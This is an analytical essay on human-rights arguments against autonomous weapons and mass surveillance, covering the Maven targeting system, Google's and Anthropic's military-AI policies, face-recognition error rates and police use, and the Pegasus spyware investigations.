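Some observers now suggest negotiating outside the CCW. Abdul Rahim's own career includes a precedent. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, the General Assembly adopted it by a vote a few days later. A treaty made that way would not bind Russia or the United States unless they chose to join, which is a serious weakness because both are developing autonomous weapons. But it could avoid the CCW's limits and cover police forces and less-lethal weapons from the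 start. For someone with Abdul Rahim's priorities, a treaty with fewer members and a wider scope might be worth more than a CCW protocol that left policing out, depending on whether the states that buy armed robots for their police would join.

### Google's promise

Abdul Rahim distrusted voluntary rules for companies as well as for states. Her main example was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to detect objects in drone footage. Google had a contract to work on it. In 2018 about 3,100 of its employees signed a letter of protest, and the company decided not to renew the contract. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. She welcomed such steps but held that ethical principles had not made technology companies accountable.

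The promise lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons, and replaced it with broader commitments to human oversight, international law and human rights. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. A reasonable person could accept this argument, but Google only had to rewrite its principles to act on it, and outsiders who had relied on the promise could not enforce it.

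The protest led Google to give up its work on Maven, but other contractors continued the programme, and the data-analysis company Palantir became central to it. If one company refuses such work, its competitors can take it on, whereas a legal prohibition would apply to all companies in the countries that adopted it.

States can also leave treaties. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, fearing Russia, began leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. But they had to give six months' notice, and a state at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. Google could abandon its principles without any such delay. A binding rule on autonomous weapons would need a similar clause, because governments would be most tempted to abandon it during a war.

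### Maven in the Iran war

By the time the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven had grown from a tool for examining footage into a system for managing targets. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

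Maven is not an autonomous weapon under Abdul Rahim's definition if people actually make the decisions to strike. In that case, the school strike cannot show what happens when a machine decides alone. The drones reported in Ukraine are much closer to the weapons she wants to ban, even though fewer people are known to have died in those attacks.

Maven does raise the problem of nominal control. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that average does not measure how carefully anyone checked them. If a hundred teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each could have spent more than two hours on a target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. If a few officers approved them all, they can have had little time to check each one. The public evidence does not establish which is closer to the truth. The reports of outdated intelligence suggest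 that even careful review can fail, because an officer who spends an hour on a target can still approve a strike on a school if every record describes it as a military building.

A ban on autonomous weapons might not have changed anything in Minab. If people approved the strike, the September definition would probably not cover it. On Sari's broad reading, software like Maven could become part of an autonomous weapon if it fed targets to a machine that fired by itself, but the Pentagon describes a different arrangement. Preventing another Minab would require rules about how people use a machine's recommendations, including how old the intelligence can be, how much time people have to review it and their duty to act on warnings. Those rules would help make human control meaningful, but a ban that required only a human decision would not include them.

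### A supplier that refuses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is a harder test of Abdul Rahim's scepticism than Google, because it kept to its position under pressure. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would not supply its models for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

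Anthropic's refusal has narrower grounds than Abdul Rahim's case for a ban. Amodei's reason was that current AI is not reliable enough for such weapons, and he allowed that they might one day prove important for national defence. More reliable AI could therefore end Anthropic's objection. Abdul Rahim would object even to a perfectly reliable weapon, because she thinks a machine should never decide to kill.

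Anthropic also has limited means of checking how its models contribute to attacks. Maven reportedly ran Claude during the Iran war. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). A supplier with so little information can write a restriction into a contract, but it can hardly verify that the officer approving each strike is exercising real judgement.

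The contract dispute is the best practical support for Abdul Rahim's preference for binding rules. When a government insists on using AI for any lawful purpose and a company agrees, the law sets the limits on that use. If the law required meaningful human control, Anthropic would not need to bargain for it, and a competitor could not win the contract by offering less. Congress could impose that requirement on the American armed forces and police without waiting for Russia's consent in Geneva.

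## Face recognition and spyware

Much of Abdul Rahim's 2019 case against autonomous weapons was about the future, but face recognition and spyware were already in use, and Amnesty International was investigating both.

Little of Amnesty's work on face recognition and spyware is in Abdul Rahim's own words. Her remarks on face recognition date from 2019, when she was deputy director of Amnesty Tech, and appear in her chapter for *Global Information Society Watch 2019*, a yearbook from the Association for Progressive Communications, and in the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Matt Mahmoudi, an Amnesty researcher on AI and human rights, spoke for Amnesty's later campaign against face recognition. Agnès Callamard, Amnesty's secretary general, and Danna Ingleton of Amnesty Tech made prominent demands about Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Their statements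 show Amnesty's policy and can't be attributed to Abdul Rahim just because she held a senior post in the same programme.

### One face among many

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and measures how similar that list is to one from another photograph. If the similarity passes a threshold, the software reports a match. With a lower threshold, it finds more of the true matches but also reports more false ones.

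To unlock by face recognition, a phone compares one face with one stored record. Its owner chose to enrol and can type a passcode if the phone fails to recognise her. A police camera above a shopping street compares every passing face with every face on a watchlist, and the people walking past have not agreed to this. The risk of error grows with the size of the watchlist.

If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, a watchlist of 10,000 people would trigger a false alert for about one passer-by in a hundred, or about 500 in a crowd of 50,000. If ten wanted people were in the crowd and the software found them all, 98 per cent of the alerts would still be wrong. Police can raise the threshold, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

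### The Rekognition test

Abdul Rahim's main evidence of error is a test of Amazon's Rekognition software by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in July 2018. The ACLU compared photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs, and Rekognition produced false matches for 28 members. Eleven of the 28, or 39 per cent, were people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress. On those figures, the software falsely matched about one in ten members of colour and one in 25 of the others. Abdul Rahim concluded that autonomous weapons could "entrench systemic discrimination".

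Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 per cent, which Amazon considered good enough for recognising chairs or hot dogs but not people. It recommended 99 per cent for police work. Amazon said it had compared members of Congress with a much larger collection of about 850,000 faces at that setting and found no false matches.

This is a good objection to treating the test as a measure of what the software could do. But customers did not have to follow Amazon's recommendation. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a prominent early police user, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not set a threshold. The test is better evidence of what can happen when police leave the settings alone. Eleven people are too few to estimate racial disparity precisely.

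The US standards agency NIST has run far larger tests. In 2019 it examined 189 algorithms and found that, in one-to-one comparisons, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some database-search algorithms showed no such gap. Accuracy has since improved greatly. In NIST results from 2025, the leading algorithm had an error rate of 0.07 per cent when searching photographs of 12 million people. Those results do not apply directly to a dark street, where faces are blurred or half hidden, and a police force may not buy the best algorithm.

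People can also turn a software error into an injustice. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph with poor footage from a shop. A security contractor who had not seen the theft had also picked him out of a set of photographs. Nobody had independently checked the software's match, and Abdul Rahim warns about this kind of nominal human control in weapons. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone.

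### What accuracy does not solve

Abdul Rahim's privacy argument is that mass surveillance is never proportionate. This argument does not depend on error rates, because software that made no mistakes would be better at recording who had attended a protest.

In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police correctly identified him from images online and then found him on the metro, apparently using face recognition for both. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The court objected to using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester, but it did not rule out all police use of face recognition.

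London is a harder case for Abdul Rahim. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts. Eight of the ten involved Black people, which is a worrying pattern even in so small a number. But the overall rate was about one false alert for every 300,000 faces, which greatly weakens the argument that live face recognition cannot work.

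The objection remains that police scanned millions of people to find fewer than a thousand. Madeleine Stone of the campaign group Big Brother Watch argues in CIVICUS's *United Kingdom* that live face recognition treats everyone as a potential suspect. The police reply that they search for particular people and immediately delete the biometric data of anyone who does not match. That makes Abdul Rahim's "never" harder to defend, because a brief comparison followed by deletion is a smaller intrusion than a permanent record of everyone's movements. The greater danger is that police could use the same cameras to look for demonstrators instead of burglars, just by uploading different photographs.

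### Ban the Scan

In June 2020, Amnesty International (2020) called for a ban on the use, development, production, sale and export of face recognition for mass surveillance by police and other government agencies. The ban would not affect people who unlock their own phones with their faces.

Amnesty launched its Ban the Scan campaign in New York in January 2021. Thousands of volunteers examined Google Street View images of road junctions and marked the cameras they saw. They counted 15,280 in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx, according to Al Jazeera's *Rights groups call for ban of ‘invasive’ face recognition tech*. More than half of them, 8,220, were in Brooklyn.

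The count covers cameras whose images the New York police could run through face recognition software. It does not show how often they did so, or whether the cameras scanned crowds live. The police mainly used the technology after an event, by comparing a still image with photographs from earlier arrests. Still, the count gave the public a map of the system when the police had not published one.

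A later analysis of all five boroughs found more cameras in areas of the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens with a higher proportion of non-white residents, and linked the surveillance to stop-and-frisk policing, according to People of Color in Tech. Differences in crime, shops or building density might explain part of the pattern, but people whom the police already stop more often would still pass more cameras.

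### Bans with exceptions

In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using face recognition, and Oakland, Somerville and Brookline soon passed bans too. These laws show that a ban is politically possible, but each covers only one city, and the United States has no general federal ban.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in publicly accessible places, with a few exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to respond to a terrorist threat or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. The Act also bans companies and governments from building face databases by indiscriminately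 scraping images from the internet or CCTV. Its rules on searching recorded footage are looser, so police could still identify demonstrators the day after a march.

The Act has two gaps that matter particularly for Abdul Rahim's argument. It does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its ban on live identification does not cover border-control areas. Gero, in *AI as a Tool for Repression and Human Rights Abuses*, argues more broadly that regulations often exclude migrants from their protections while states test new technologies on them.

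The United Kingdom, by contrast, is expanding police use of live face recognition. The Metropolitan Police began installing permanent live face recognition cameras in south London, and the government opened a £20 million tender to expand the technology nationwide. Stone pointed out in Biometric Update's *Amnesty International urges Scotland to ban live facial recognition for law enforcement* that no specific legislation governed police use. General privacy and equality law does apply, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. In March 2026, Amnesty asked Police Scotland to abandon its plans for the technology. Amnesty International's *Scotland* describes live face recognition as "incompatible" with the country's human-rights obligations.

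### The Pegasus Project

Face recognition tracks people in public places, while Pegasus spyware monitors them through their own phones. Pegasus can copy a phone's data and switch on its camera or microphone, as Dawn's *Amnesty calls for moratorium on surveillance technology* (2021) explains. Some attacks are "zero-click", meaning that they work without the owner opening a link or touching the phone.

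The Pegasus Project began with a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. According to PEN America's *States must implement moratorium on surveillance tech*, more than 80 journalists from 16 media organisations worked on it, and Forbidden Stories, a non-profit in Paris, coordinated them. The journalists believed that NSO's government clients had selected the numbers as potential targets. They identified some of the owners, and Amnesty's Security Lab examined the phones of those who agreed.

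The lab looked for suspicious processes in the phones' logs and for web addresses it had linked to earlier Pegasus attacks. Amnesty International (2021) describes how it connected new zero-click attacks with known attacks on human-rights defenders. The lab checked 67 phones and found signs of successful infection on 23 and of attempted infection on another 14. Tests on the remaining 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reviewed the method and found it sound.

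A number's presence on the list did not prove that the phone was infected. A client might have considered a target and never attacked, or the attack might have failed. The lab found traces on 37 of the 67 phones it checked, but it checked phones it had reason to suspect, so that proportion cannot be applied to the whole list. On some phones, though, the traces began within seconds of the time recorded beside the number, which is difficult to explain if the list had nothing to do with Pegasus.

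NSO denied that the list showed its clients' targets. It also maintained that governments used Pegasus only to "investigate terrorism and crime" and that the software "leaves no traces whatsoever". In reply, Amnesty International (2021) presented its forensic report as proof that both claims about Pegasus were false. The traces on the phones of journalists and activists are strong evidence that Amnesty was right.

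Common Dreams (2021) reported that Amnesty had found evidence of spyware attacks on close associates of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi before and after Saudi agents murdered him in 2018. NSO said its technology had no connection with the murder. The evidence from the phones shows that people close to Khashoggi were under surveillance, but not that his killers used the information collected.

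Shortly before the project's findings came out, Ingleton asked states to halt sales and transfers of surveillance equipment until they had rules to protect human rights. In Amnesty International's *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"*, she said that NSO's report on its own conduct "reads more like a sales brochure". UN experts also called for a moratorium in August 2021. Global Issues' *Spyware* (2021) noted that the international community had ignored a UN expert's call for one in May 2019. Costa Rica became the first country to support a moratorium in 2022, but most governments did not follow.

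### Export licences and court orders

NSO already needed a licence from Israel's defence ministry to export Pegasus. Amnesty asked a Tel Aviv court to revoke that licence after an alleged attack on one of its staff. In July 2020 the judge rejected the petition, finding "no evidence" of an attempt to monitor a human rights activist through his phone, SecurityWeek reported.

Controls tightened after the Pegasus Project. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist that restricts its access to American technology, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy its cyber products from 102 to 37. But the abuse continued, and Amnesty International's *Serbia* reports evidence that two investigative journalists were targeted with Pegasus in February 2025.

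The strongest legal action came from a company, WhatsApp, which sued NSO in California in October 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 people through its servers. Leaked documents suggested that Israeli officials had seized files from NSO in 2020 to keep them out of the case. Amnesty International argued in *Israel’s attempt to sway WhatsApp case casts doubt on its ability* (2024) that this undermined Israel's credibility as a regulator.

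In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay more than $167 million. Amnesty International's *Global* (2025) called the verdict a "momentous win". That October the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. Smalley (2025), in *USA*, reported that NSO appealed, calling the ruling "catastrophic" for its business. The appeal was still pending in May 2026, when the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) joined other groups in urging the court to keep the order. CPJ (2026) said that without it NSO would continue to enable human-rights violations.

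The WhatsApp case shows that a court can restrain a spyware company, but the damages would go to WhatsApp, not to the people whose phones NSO's clients attacked. WhatsApp sued for hacking and breach of contract. Few journalists could pay for six years of litigation, and the court's order does not protect them from attacks through other apps.

Pegasus also complicates Abdul Rahim's preference for binding rules. Israel's licensing system was binding, but the government that issued the licences had its own reasons to approve sales and protect the seller. A treaty that left each state to approve its own exports of autonomous weapons could have the same weakness. Spyware is otherwise a limited comparison for such weapons, because a government client chooses whom Pegasus targets, and the software collects information without applying force.

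### From surveillance to targeting

Abdul Rahim herself linked surveillance to autonomous weapons more directly. On the podcast, she described data collection, algorithms and face recognition as components of a fully autonomous weapon, so she worried that developing such weapons would encourage mass surveillance.

Privacy International (2026) raises the same concern and calls for data protection throughout the design, deployment and oversight of autonomous weapons, both in and outside armed conflict. It does not regard these weapons as a distinct category of technology. This fits Abdul Rahim's account, in which the danger comes from connecting a camera, a database and a gun, each of which may be familiar.

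Restricting surveillance now could also make some autonomous weapons harder to build later. A police force with a large face database and a network of cameras already has much of what it needs to find particular people, so adding a weapon might require little new data.

Abdul Rahim overstates the link when she says that these weapons will have face recognition, since a gun that fired at anything warm would not need it. Her argument is strongest for weapons that target named individuals or members of a particular group. The London figures would be less reassuring for those weapons. After each of the year's ten false alerts, an officer could check the face and apologise, but a weapon that fired on a match would do so before anyone could check.

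Abdul Rahim's own example was an EU border project that used AI to question travellers and judge from their answers and facial expressions whether they were telling the truth. She acknowledged that this was "very different" from an autonomous weapon, but asked whether a later system might recognise people's faces and use force against them as they tried to cross. Even a correct match would identify someone without showing that they posed an imminent threat.
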